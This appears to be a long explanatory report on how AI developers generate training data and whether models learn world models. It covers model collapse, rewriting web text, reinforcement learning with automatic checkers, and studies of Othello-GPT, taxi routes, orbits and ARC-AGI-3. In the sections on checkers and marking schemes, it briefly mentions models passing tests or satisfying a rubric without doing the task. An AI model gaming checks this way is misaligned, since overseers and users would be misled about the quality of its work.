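Developers who run short of human text can use models to produce more training data. They can ask a model for new pretraining text, usually by giving it a web page to rewrite. They can also set a model tasks, let it attempt each one several times, and reinforce the attempts that pass an automatic check. A model can get worse when it learns from its own output, which is the best-known objection to these methods. Whether it does depends on what else is in the training data and on whether anything checks the output first.

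### How a model forgets

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) calls the effect model collapse. Early on, a model loses the rare parts of its data. Later, its output often loses much of its variety and bears little resemblance to the original data.

A bell curve is enough to show how this works. Suppose some data follow a bell curve with a variance of 1 (variance is the average squared distance from the centre). A statistician draws 100 numbers from the curve, fits a new curve to them, discards them, draws 100 numbers from the new curve, and carries on in this way. Each new curve takes its centre from the average of its 100 numbers. Numbers lie closer to their own average than to the true centre, so their measured spread comes out too small, by a factor of 99/100 on average. After 100 generations, the expected variance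 is

0.99^100 ≈ 0.37

or 37% of what it was at the start.

*Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) shows that the curve collapses even with the usual correction, which divides the sum of squared distances by 99 instead of 100 to keep the expected variance at 1. With the correction, each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1. The product of many such factors usually shrinks, but in a few runs it grows enough to keep the average variance at 1. After 100 generations, a typical run has about 36% of its original variance, compared with about 13% without the correction.

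Larger samples slow the collapse roughly in proportion to their size. Suresh and colleagues derive a similar result for words, assuming each generation of models learns only word frequencies from the previous one's output. By their formula, a word that occurred 100 times in the original text is almost certain to survive ten generations, while a word that occurred once has only about a 16% chance. They conclude that forgetting takes a long time. That is less reassuring for rare facts than for common words, because models already see too few examples of rare facts.

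Shumailov and colleagues also tested a language model, Meta's OPT with 125 million parameters. They trained it further on Wikipedia articles, had it write a replacement for the whole collection 64 tokens at a time, trained the next generation on the replacement, and repeated the process. Later generations predicted real articles less well and produced some text that the first model would never have written. When the team kept a random 10% of the original articles in each generation's training data, the damage was minor.

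### Keeping the human text

Developers have no reason to throw away their old data when they train a new model. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, tested what happens if they keep it. They trained small language models, with 9 million to 125 million parameters, on simple children's stories. The loss rose when each generation's stories replaced the previous ones, but stayed level or fell when the new stories were added to the old. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original stories, so the experiment shows the value of keeping the first dataset rather than of human authorship.

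For linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data, the team could calculate the error exactly. If the first fit has a squared error of e, the error after n generations is

- n × e, if each dataset replaces the last
- (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) × e, if the datasets accumulate

The second sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. Generation i makes up only 1/i of the accumulated data, so its noise adds 1/i² to the squared error. After 100 generations, this error is 100 times the original if each generation's data replaces the last, and about 1.6 times the original if the data accumulates.

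By the same formula, though, the error is lowest at the start, when the model has been trained only on real data. Each addition of its own output makes the fit slightly worse. Accumulation therefore limits the harm from generated data, but doesn't explain how such data could help. Accumulation also worked less well for a simple image model trained on faces, whose error still rose slowly. The model also seemed to stop drawing details such as glasses.

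Researchers also disagree about what counts as collapse. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in the research literature. In one case, an image generator's error doubled within five generations and then levelled off. One team called this collapse because the error had risen, while another disagreed because it had stopped rising. The OPT result can be disputed in the same way, since the model's perplexity eventually settled 12.5% to 50% above the first generation's. Schaeffer, who also worked on the accumulation study, thinks a general breakdown is easy to avoid but takes the loss of rare data seriously.

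The open web is a harder case because human and generated text are mixed and developers cannot reliably tell them apart. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, modelled this case with bell curves. They proved that the fitted curve still approaches the true one if every new batch contains some fixed share of real data, however small, but the share affects how fast. If less than half of each batch is generated, the estimated centre improves at the same rate as with real data alone. If 90% is generated, their model implies that halving the squared error eventually takes about 32 times as much data, compared with twice as much when all the data is real.

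Such guarantees also require the model to be well behaved. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) gives artificial examples in which collapse happens arbitrarily fast even though the data accumulate. The theory is thus a good reason to keep human text and to label generated text where possible, but it doesn't predict how a full-sized language model will behave.

### Rewriting the web

Research on model collapse usually treats a perfect copy of the original data as the goal. Developers instead try to improve on the original, because much web text is badly written and a model may learn more from a clearer version. They give a model an existing page and ask it to restate the contents, for example as an encyclopedia article or as questions and answers.

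Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, 2025) measured the effect of synthetic data by training more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. At the larger data budgets, models trained on one-third rewritten text and two-thirds ordinary web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone. Training on rewritten text alone had no such advantage. The best share of text rewritten in an encyclopedic style was about 30%, while that of question-and-answer text fell from about 50% towards 30% as the models and datasets grew.

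Text that a model writes from scratch did worse. The team had a model write textbook chapters on topics taken from web pages, and training on these chapters alone gave a clearly higher loss than training on web text. A mixture with one-third textbooks overtook web text after about 20 billion tokens, but a mixture with two-thirds did not. The difference fits the theory of collapse, because an invented chapter contains only what the model tends to write and lacks the variety that a rewritten page keeps from its source.

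Part of the fivefold to tenfold gain probably comes from cleaning up poor text. Kang's team compared the mixtures with unfiltered web pages, which no leading developer would use, and they liken the encyclopedic rewriting to aggressive filtering. They also tested only one round of generated data, so their results don't rule out a gradual loss of variety over several rounds.

DatologyAI, a company that sells data preparation, ran a more direct test of the text shortage in *BeyondWeb* (2025). It trained models with a billion parameters on 20 billion tokens each and averaged their scores over 14 tests. Most of the models had only 10 billion tokens of good web text to learn from, and the company filled the other half of the budget in different ways:

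| Training text | Average score |
|---|---|
| 10 billion real tokens, read twice | 45.5% |
| 20 billion real tokens, read once | 46.2% |
| 10 billion real tokens and a model's continuations of them | 46.2% |
| 10 billion real tokens and summaries | 46.7% |
| 10 billion real tokens and a rewritten version of them | 49.2% |
| DatologyAI's full method | 50.4% |

On these tests, adding a rewritten version of the same text helped more than doubling the amount of real text. However, the rewriting model had itself been trained on far more than 20 billion tokens and may have added knowledge from that training. DatologyAI acknowledges this problem for the continuations, and it could affect the rewritten text too. A developer that had already used all the good text would have no model trained on more of it to supply such knowledge.

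But borrowed knowledge is unlikely to explain the whole gain. If it did, larger rewriting models should produce better training data, since they know more. DatologyAI found little improvement beyond 3 billion parameters, and Kang and colleagues found that a model with 70 billion parameters produced no better data than one with 8 billion. Rewriting may help partly because it states each fact in another form, or in one closer to how people use chatbots. DatologyAI estimates that less than 2.7% of web text is conversational.

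More recent work has tried to separate the gains from using text better from those that come from a stronger model's knowledge. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) describes a method, SynPro, that adapts the generated text to the model being trained and does not rely on a stronger teacher. It reports that SynPro matched the effect of 5.2 times as many unique tokens as simple repetition did, and 3 times as many as an earlier rewriting method did. If the 5.2-fold gain held for the largest models, it would postpone the shortage of text by about as long as Kim and colleagues' ensembles could. The two gains may overlap, because both come from learning more from the same text.

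*Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) rewrites each document several times in the style of Wikipedia. The rewrites average 708 tokens, against 1,243 for the originals, so each one probably leaves something out. The method keeps the original documents in the training mixture. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) compared instructions, rewriting models and source texts, then used the best combination to make a public dataset of 486 billion tokens, equal to only 1.5% of the amount of text used for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

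Rewriting has been tested in larger experiments than ensembles have. In DatologyAI's test on a trillion tokens, a model with a billion parameters scored 57.4% with the company's method and 50.7% with lightly filtered web text. The company also says the developers of Kimi K2, Qwen-2.5, Grok and GPT-5 have reported using or benefiting from rewritten text. However, Kang's fitted curves suggest that the best share of rewritten text is smaller for larger models, so it could be below 30% for a leading model.

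### Practice with a checker

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks the model's output before the model learns from it, a step missing from the bell-curve example. Developers often train chatbots using a second model that has learned from human preferences to score answers. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that developers can skip this second model for many reasoning tasks because a computer can check the result. *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the simplest version, in which the model writes out its reasoning and puts its final answer in a marked place. A program then gives a reward of 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not.

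DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025, made the method widely known. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Quantum Reasoning* (2026) explains that DeepSeek rewarded the model for correct answers and the right format, but didn't grade its reasoning. The model could therefore try any line of reasoning that led to correct answers, and during training it began to check and reconsider its own work.

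DeepSeek's training algorithm, which *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as the usual choice for this kind of training, compares several attempts at the same problem. As *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out, each attempt gets a score:

score = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

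Suppose a model makes eight attempts and two are right. The average reward is 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each right attempt scores 0.75/0.433, or +1.73, and each wrong one scores −0.25/0.433, or −0.58. The algorithm then makes the tokens in the right attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely, in proportion to the scores. A success scores higher when it is rarer. If only one of the eight were right, it would score +2.65.

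If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the average, so every score is zero and the model learns nothing. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has only about an 8% chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts, so it learns very slowly from problems this hard.

The new information in this process comes from the checker. The model could already write all eight attempts but could not identify the two correct ones. At a success rate of one in four, each verdict provides about 0.8 bits of information, so all eight provide about 6.5 bits, even if the attempts run to tens of thousands of tokens. By comparison, a 500-token page contains about 1,450 bits that a model as good as Chinchilla cannot predict. Many of those bits reflect arbitrary wording, however, whereas each verdict is about whether the model's method works.

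The checker's source of information depends on the task. For a mathematics problem with an answer key, people have already supplied the solution. For a program, the computer supplies the information by running the code. Running code therefore readily produces action records, which are scarce according to the fourth premise.

The check can also miss errors. A program that compares only final answers gives full reward to a lucky guess, and code can pass a set of software tests without doing what the user wanted. These missed errors can build up in training much as errors do in model collapse.

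### Where the problems come from

A model needs a steady supply of problems it can solve sometimes but not always. *Absolute Zero*, a 2025 paper by Andrew Zhao and colleagues, had the model invent these problems. The model writes a short program and an input, and a computer runs the program to find the output. The model then has to predict the output, find an input that gives a particular output, or reconstruct the program from examples.

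The model also earns a reward for setting good problems. The reward is one minus the share of attempts that succeed, or zero if none do. A problem the model solves in two of eight attempts earns 0.75, while one it always solves earns nothing. Zhao's team used no human-written problems in this stage, yet reported better average results in programming and mathematics than comparable models trained on tens of thousands of them. They started from a model that had already learned from human text and code, so the result doesn't show that AI can do without human data.

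This method can provide practice in anything a computer can run, but a model cannot so easily invent its own practice in accountancy, because running a program won't reveal what a client or a tax inspector would accept. Developers therefore buy training environments, which typically include a copy of the software a worker uses, a set of tasks and a way to score the results. Forethought mentions Mechanize, a start-up that builds difficult environments from real software systems, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company that has moved from crowd workers to qualified experts.

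Developers also pay experts to demonstrate their work. OpenAI has reportedly hired former investment bankers to build financial models under the name Project Mercury. The training data may already contain plenty of finished spreadsheets, but they don't show the steps an analyst took to choose the assumptions, find an error and rebuild a sheet. Forethought uses this as an example of missing coverage, because more finished spreadsheets wouldn't supply those steps.

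A model can keep learning in an environment after the demonstrations run out. For example, a program can check whether a balance sheet adds up, and the model can practise until its balance sheets always do. It is much harder to check automatically whether a forecast of 8% growth is sensible, so the model may have to learn that from the bankers' examples.

### New abilities or more reliable old ones

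If reinforcement learning only makes a model better at what it could already do, it won't make up for skills missing from human text. Yang Yue and colleagues raised this possibility in 2025, when they compared models before and after such training using pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) summarises their finding that training often improved pass@1 but didn't widen the range of problems a model could solve given many attempts, and sometimes narrowed it.

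An invented example shows how both results can be true. Suppose the original model solves problem A 10% of the time and problem B 1% of the time. Its average pass@1 is 5.5%, but with 256 attempts it nearly always solves A and has a 92% chance of solving B, so its average pass@256 is 96%. If training raises its success on A to 90% but removes the rare method that worked on B, pass@1 rises to 45% and pass@256 falls to 50%.

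Such an outcome is plausible because the algorithm can only strengthen attempts that the model has already made, so it cannot help with problems on which every attempt fails. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* argues that a suitable sequence of training problems can overcome this limit by giving the model some successes to learn from before it reaches the hardest problems.

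Longer training on more varied tasks may also help. *ProRL*, a 2025 paper from researchers at Nvidia, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction-following. The trained model solved some tasks that the original had failed on every attempt. This contradicts the strongest form of Yue's conclusion, though the original model might have succeeded with more attempts.

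*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers a way to reconcile the findings. It argues that training improves small steps the model can already do, which the model can then combine into solutions it could not reach before. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time. It solves the whole problem about once in 1,000 attempts, so 256 attempts give it a 22% chance of solving it at least once. If practice raises its success on each step to 90%, it solves the whole problem on the first attempt 35% of the time. Anyone testing only the whole problem would seem to see a new ability, although the model has just become more reliable at steps it could already do.

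The calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that the model can already identify which ones to take. It mainly shows that the answer depends on whether researchers test whole problems or the steps within them. For practical work, reliability may matter more than the distinction. A user who cannot check the answers benefits far more from a model that is right nine times in ten than from one that is right once in 256 attempts.

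The evidence favours Yue's account for short training on a narrow set of problems, and his critics' account for long or carefully arranged training. Neither side shows that a model can learn a skill for which it has no useful starting point. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* notes that successes are especially rare when a model has never met the subject or the style of reasoning. The model therefore first has to learn enough from text, demonstrations or easier problems to succeed some of the time.

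### Which shortages these methods relieve

| Method | Quantity | Quality | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting web text | Stretches the existing stock a few times | Improves badly written sources | Adds new formats but few new facts |
| Practice with a checker | Large where problems are plentiful | Selects attempts with correct results | Extends skills that the model can already begin to use |
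| Problems set by the model | Limited mainly by computing power | Adjusts difficulty as the model improves | Covers only what a computer can run |
| Expert demonstrations and bought environments | Small and expensive | High, if the experts are good | Adds new skills, one kind of work at a time |

These methods help most in programming and mathematics, where a shortage of human text need not stop progress. The computing power needed to generate and check attempts may limit progress there more than the shortage does. For general knowledge, rewriting existing text can delay the shortage, but it can't supply facts about events that nobody wrote about.

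Coverage is harder to extend, because so far this has mostly required people who know what the work involves and what counts as success. How much of this human effort AI needs depends largely on transfer, meaning how much practice on one kind of task improves performance on another.

### Tasks without a checker

There is some evidence that skills transfer between checkable subjects. The model in *Absolute Zero* practised only on programming tasks and also improved at mathematics. But both subjects rely on exact reasoning in small steps, so the result is little evidence that such practice would improve a model at writing a persuasive letter or deciding which of two experiments to run.

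The evidence from 2026 on wider transfer is weaker. Forethought's doubts about it are a general judgement, not an experimental result. Companies' spending is consistent with those doubts. OpenAI pays investment bankers for demonstrations, which it would have less reason to do if practice in programming taught a model to do their job.

Researchers are looking for rewards that don't require a known answer. *SARL* (2026) describes the need for checkable answers as a bottleneck in subjects where the truth is ambiguous, and proposes rewarding the structure of a model's reasoning instead. This may encourage more orderly thinking, but a well-organised argument can still reach a false conclusion. Unless some part of the process checks the conclusion against the world, the training adds no new information about whether the conclusion is true.

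Developers can also write a marking scheme and have another model apply it. This brings in the knowledge of whoever wrote the scheme, and it may work well for a legal memo that has to mention certain cases. It works less well where experts can't say what makes one piece of work better than another. The model being trained may also learn to satisfy the scheme without doing the task well.

Physical skills present a different problem. Success is often easy to check, since a camera can show whether a robot put a glass on the shelf or broke it, but making the attempts is expensive, as it is with self-driving cars. Robots could therefore learn from their own checked attempts if they could make them cheaply in an accurate simulation, which is one reason developers want to build simulated worlds.

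## Do language models already contain models of the world?

The clearest evidence comes from networks far smaller than a chatbot, trained on board-game moves, taxi routes or planetary orbits. Researchers know the true state and rules of these small worlds, so they can compare them with what the network has learned. These networks usually have a decodable world model, the weaker of the two kinds. Some also have a nearly coherent one, which depends heavily on what the training data covers. There is less evidence about large language models, and it comes mostly from their behaviour.

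### Reading the board from a list of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board, and each move must trap at least one enemy disc and flip it to the player's own colour. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) describes a small language model, Othello-GPT, trained on games written as lists of moves. Each token stood for one of the 60 squares where a player can place a disc. Nothing in the data showed that there was a board, which squares were neighbours or that discs had colours. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, the network's top prediction broke the rules 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training.

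Memorisation can't explain this. The team chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another network without any game that began with it, which removed a quarter of all possible games. The network's error rate was still only 0.02%.

The team looked for a representation of the board inside Othello-GPT using a probe, a small second network trained to predict a fact from the first network's internal activity. As Othello-GPT processes a game, each of its eight layers turns the moves so far into 512 numbers. The team trained the probe to predict from these numbers whether each square was empty, black or white. At the seventh layer, the probe misclassified only 1.7% of squares. The same kind of probe misclassified 26% of squares on an untrained network, so most of its success depended on what Othello-GPT had learned.

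A simpler, linear probe, which can only add up the numbers with different weights, was wrong more than 20% of the time. This weakened the evidence, because a more complicated probe might be working out the board for itself. Neel Nanda and colleagues removed most of the doubt in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023). The first team had looked for black and white discs, but the network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move. The same internal value therefore means black on one turn and white on the next, and a linear probe can't adjust for the change. A linear probe can read the board if researchers label the discs "mine" and "theirs" instead. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), Yuan and Søgaard trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen, and recovered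 the board layout with up to 99% accuracy.

Even if a probe can read the board from the network's internal numbers, the network might not use that board to predict moves. To test this, Li and colleagues chose a disc and adjusted the internal numbers until the probe read it as the other colour. They had to repeat the edit in each later layer, because the network otherwise tended to restore the original disc. They then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the edited board. The predictions contained an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 if the edit had not changed the predictions.

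The edits worked just as well on boards that no legal game can reach, so the network could not have memorised the right moves for those boards. It works out legal moves from an internal representation of the board that nobody gave it. This strongly supports the argument that learning to predict can produce a world model, at least in a world where the moves determine the whole state, whereas ordinary text leaves most of the state unmentioned.

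### Two routes to the same corner

A network can make legal moves in a game without much of a world model. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, although it keeps no record of the board.

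Their own test looks several steps ahead and has two parts:

- **Compression.** If two histories lead to the same state, the model must allow the same continuations after both.
- **Distinction.** If two histories lead to different states, some continuation is possible after one but not the other, and the model must tell them apart.

They applied the test to networks trained on taxi directions for Manhattan, which has 4,580 intersections on their map. Each training example gave a start, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" or "east". The state is the taxi's position and destination. One network learned from the shortest routes between places where real taxis had picked up and dropped off passengers. A second learned from the shortest routes on maps with street lengths altered to imitate traffic. A third learned from random drives.

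| | Shortest routes | Shortest routes with traffic | Random drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training routes | 2.9 million | 31 million | 91 million |
| Next turn is legal | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| Probe finds the right intersection | 91% | 92% | 99% |
| Compression | 10% | 5% | 50% |
| Distinction (share of true differences found) | 20% | 24% | 100% |
| Valid routes when 10% of turns are detours | 6% | 4% | 100% |

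The first network gave the shortest route for 97% of new trips. But it often failed when the researchers replaced its chosen turn with the legal turn it had rated lowest. Replacing 1% of turns this way cut the share of valid routes from 99% to 66%, even though a route to the destination always remained.

The network trained on random drives coped far better, completing about half its routes even when three-quarters of its turns were detours. Yet its map of Manhattan was wrong too. Vafa and colleagues reconstructed the map from the network's routes, adding a false street only when they could not otherwise explain a route. The result had streets that crossed over others like flyovers, and streets labelled north-west that ran east. To check whether occasional errors could explain this, they added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the network made them. The map reconstructed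 from those routes was much closer to the real one.

The tests are strict, so a low score can result from rare errors. For each pair of histories, the compression test samples 30 continuations, and a single mismatch counts as failure. If each continuation had 50 turns and mismatches were independent, a network that treated the two histories differently once in 2,200 turns would fail half the time. The random-drive network's score of 50% therefore doesn't mean that it had half the city wrong.

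Low distinction scores also result partly from the training task. A network with a perfect map that predicted only efficient turns would give legal but roundabout turns almost no probability, so it would miss many of the differences the test measures. This objection doesn't apply to the detours, since a network with a good map could find a new route from wherever it ended up.

Some of the failures may come from the design of the networks. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) repeated the taxi experiment with 48-layer networks and reports that adding layers helped a lot but widening them hardly did. It also limited the test to trips that did not need longer plans than those in training. However, Vafa's random-drive network already had 48 layers, so a lack of depth doesn't explain its impossible streets.

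### Random games and championship games

Vafa and colleagues also tested two versions of Othello-GPT, the one trained on random games and another trained on games from human championships. When two openings led to the same board, the random-game network treated them alike 98% of the time, while the championship network almost never did. When the team replaced 10% of moves with other legal moves at random, the random-game network completed 97% of games without an illegal move, and the championship network completed 5%.

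Champions' games are better examples of how to play Othello but less useful for learning its rules, because strong players avoid most legal moves. A network trained only on these games seldom sees what follows a bad move. Li's probe could still read about 90% of squares correctly from the championship network, even though the network lacked a coherent model of the game.

Coverage may not be the only reason, because the random-game network also trained on roughly 180 times as many games as the championship network (20 million against about 112,000). The taxi experiment helps to separate the effect of coverage from the effect of quantity. Adding traffic gave the second network more than ten times as many routes as the first, but the routes were all still efficient, and its scores barely changed. Random drives gave the third network only three times as many routes as the second, and its scores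 rose sharply. The comparison isn't fully controlled, but it suggests that what the routes covered mattered more than how many there were.

Human text has some of the same bias as championship games. People usually do sensible things and write about what they did, so few documents record what follows an absurd action. The bias is weaker in text because text also includes accident reports, failed experiments and complaints. Training a model with an automatic checker could supply some of the missing examples, because the training would include the model's own mistakes and their results.

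The same study tested large language models on puzzles about three people and three seats. A clue might place one person in seat 1 or put two people two seats apart. When the clues fixed everyone's place, GPT-4 solved every puzzle. GPT-4 was then given two different sets of clues that left the same arrangements possible, and asked which further statements could be true. It treated the two sets alike only 21% of the time. The best of the eight models tested, a version of Alibaba's Qwen 1.5, did so 53% of the time.

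This test is also strict, because it used up to five further statements for each pair and one disagreement was enough to fail. If the answers were independent, a model that agreed with itself on 73% of statements would score 21%. Agreement of 73% is still poor for such a simple puzzle, but these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence about later ones.

### Orbits without gravity

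A network may also fail to apply what it has learned to a new task. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, by Vafa and three colleagues, tests this with a 109-million-parameter network trained on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict each planet's next position. On new solar systems, its predictions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is an exact fit.

Newton explained such orbits with a force that depends on the masses of the two bodies, m₁ and m₂, and the distance r between them:

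F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

If the network had learned this law, it should have been able to predict the force from only a few examples. The team trained it on some true forces, collected its predictions for other cases, and used a program to search for the formula that best fit those predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and all five were wrong. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance. A comparison model given the true masses, positions and velocities produced Newton's law every time.

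The team ran a similar test on Othello. They gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, and trained networks on a few examples. A network that relies on the board should give the same label to any two games that end in the same position. Earlier training on 20 million games did not make a transformer better at this. It scored 0.70 with that training and 0.71 without. The earlier training also made it more likely to confuse different boards, especially boards with the same legal moves.

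This result is compatible with the evidence that Othello-GPT has a coherent board, because the tests measure different things. Editing and compression show how a network predicts moves, the task it was trained for. The labels show what it relies on when it learns something new from a few examples, and the set of legal moves is an easy shortcut. A network can therefore compute moves from an internal board without using that board for other purposes.

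Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute part of the orbit result to how the network received its data. The first team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and made each interval a token, so at the start of training the tokens for neighbouring positions were as unrelated as any two words. Even after training on 20 billion tokens, a linear probe recovered the coordinates with an R² of only 0.86, which is too imprecise to calculate r reliably. In a simpler experiment with waves, the fitted formula implies that doubling the number of intervals would require about 2.2 times as much data to form an equally accurate internal map.

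Liu and colleagues instead gave a network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. They added small random errors to the training data so that the network would learn to recover from its own mistakes. What it learned depended on how many past positions it was given. A probe could read the dimensions of the planet's elliptical path almost perfectly and the force less well when the network had 100 positions, but with only two it could read the force with an R² of 0.999 and the ellipse less well.

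The reason is that, over a short time step, a planet's motion follows

next position ≈ 2 × present position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

A network given two of a planet's positions has to compute the acceleration, which gravity determines. With 100 positions, it can instead fit an ellipse and continue the curve, as Johannes Kepler did before Newton explained why planets move that way.

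These experiments show that a transformer can represent Newton's force, but the researchers chose two positions because they already knew the physics. Their probes show only that the force can be decoded from the network, whereas the earlier study tested whether a network could use it for a new task. The network that fitted ellipses also made better long-range predictions. Training for accurate prediction can therefore favour a good description of familiar motion over the law behind it, which matters when the task changes.

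### What a capable agent must have learned

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) start with what an agent can do and prove what it must have learned. They use "world model" to mean an action-conditioned model, which gives the probability of each outcome of each action in each state.

The theorem makes two sets of assumptions:

- **The environment.** It has a finite number of states, the agent can see the full state and get from any state to any other, and the rules never change.
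- **The agent.** It can pursue any goal made of up to n steps in sequence, including goals that offer a choice between sequences. Its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. If δ is 0.2, for example, it succeeds at least 80% as often.

To see how the proof works, imagine a robot that repeatedly nudges a glass and stands it back up whenever it falls. Each nudge tips the glass over with probability p. A researcher who wants to find p without examining the robot's internal workings asks the robot to choose between two goals. One is for the glass to tip over at most r times in n nudges, and the other is for it to tip over more than r times. The robot can't influence how often the glass tips over, so it should choose the more likely result.

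If p is 0.3 and n is 100, the glass will probably tip over about 30 times. A good robot therefore chooses "more than r" when r is 10 and "at most r" when r is 50. The researcher raises r one step at a time until the robot switches, which happens near 30, and concludes that p is about 0.3. Repeating this for every state, action and outcome recovers the whole world model from the robot's choices alone.

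A less competent robot may switch too early or too late, which makes the estimate less precise. For an estimate p̂, the theorem guarantees that

|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

With p at 0.3, δ at 0.2 and n at 101, the error is at most about 0.07. If the robot can handle goals with 10,001 steps, the maximum error falls to about 0.007. Even if it succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible robot on goals that long, the maximum is about 0.02. So an agent that can pursue long goals must have an accurate model, even if it often fails.

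The guarantee is weak for rare events. If the glass tips over once in 1,000 nudges, the error for a robot with n = 101 and δ = 0.2 can be 0.005, five times the true probability. Such a robot could behave as if the glass never tips over.

Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that considers only the immediate result of its next action can choose perfectly without a recoverable model of the world. It needs to know which action is best but not how likely each outcome is.

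They tested a version of the method on an artificial environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption about competence, but the average error in the recovered model still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agent learned to handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and to environments they can only partly observe. The method fails if every state looks the same, because the best choice then need not depend on the probabilities.

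One objection is that the goals in the proof are really questions about probability. Asking a robot to choose correctly between "at most 30 falls" and "more than 30" is almost asking it for p. An agent could do a lot of useful work but be bad at such artificial choices, and then the theorem wouldn't apply to it. Richens and colleagues expect that other simple tasks would also be enough to recover a model, but they leave finding those tasks to others.

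The theorem supports the third premise of the data paradox, that human-level ability needs a world model. It also weakens Brooks's argument that a robot can use the world as its own model. If a robot can pursue long and varied goals, its behaviour must contain the information needed to predict what the glass will do, even if the robot keeps looking at it.

However, the proof doesn't show that the agent uses this information to plan or needs a separate module for it. It also doesn't show whether the agent can get the information from text, video or practice. LeCun and Sutskever could both accept the theorem because it doesn't address their disagreement, which is about how to acquire a world model.

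### Learning the rules of an unfamiliar game

A person can start an unfamiliar computer game, press a few buttons and soon work out what they do. ARC-AGI-3, a test from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, measures how well an AI agent can do the same. Unlike the Othello and taxi networks, the agent doesn't get millions of examples from the world it will be tested on.

The first two versions of the test used static puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that the third requires exploration, planning, memory and working out the goal. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes a preview with six games of eight to ten levels each, in which every level introduced something new. The full version was to have more than 1,000 levels in over 150 environments, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026).

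In the preview, an agent could take up to 96,000 steps in a game, and the number of steps only broke ties. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that the full version compares the number of actions an agent takes with the number human players take, so an agent that tries every possibility scores badly. To score well, an agent has to learn from each action what the next one is likely to do, which is close to building an action-conditioned world model.

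People can solve all of the test's environments, but the leading AI systems scored below 1% when it came out in March 2026. Its designers knew of no other general test of agents that AI had not yet mastered.

A low score when a test launches is weak evidence of how later models will do. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, scores on the first version of the test stayed below 20% for five years. A competition in 2024 then brought rapid progress, and its winner reached 55.5%.

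A high score is also hard to interpret, because it can depend on the software around the network. An agent that loses track of what it has tried must repeat its experiments, which uses extra actions. Software that keeps good notes could let it remember the rules it has discovered. Some of its model of the game would then be in the notes rather than in the network's parameters, which are fixed before play starts. This may not matter in practice, but it means the score can't show whether language models already contain world models.

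Practice on similar games could also raise a model's score. The designers warn that earlier versions of the test became easier to overfit as developers collected training data for them. Interactive games suit this kind of practice because a program can check whether the model succeeded. A model that scores well because of such practice may have learned this family of games rather than a general way to explore.

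Success on truly unfamiliar games is good evidence that an agent can learn the rules of a new environment from its own actions. But a small grid leaves out most of what makes physical modelling difficult. An agent in a grid game can try a move with little time or risk and see exactly what it does, whereas a robot picking up a wet glass could drop it and has only imprecise sensor readings of the result.

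## World models that predict video

A robot could avoid much slow and costly practice by learning inside a model that predicts what its camera would show after each action. Researchers have tested this idea most thoroughly in computer games, where software can record every key press along with the picture. Most video has no such record, so it is more useful as training data if a model needs few recorded actions.

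### Compress, predict, decode

A system of this kind usually has four parts. An encoder compresses each frame of video into a representation. A dynamics model predicts the next representation from the current one and an action. A decoder turns a representation back into an image. An agent uses the representation to choose the next action.

After training, the agent can practise inside the dynamics model's predictions, without a camera or a game. This practice doesn't need the decoder, which mainly lets researchers compare representations with real frames and watch what the agent is doing.

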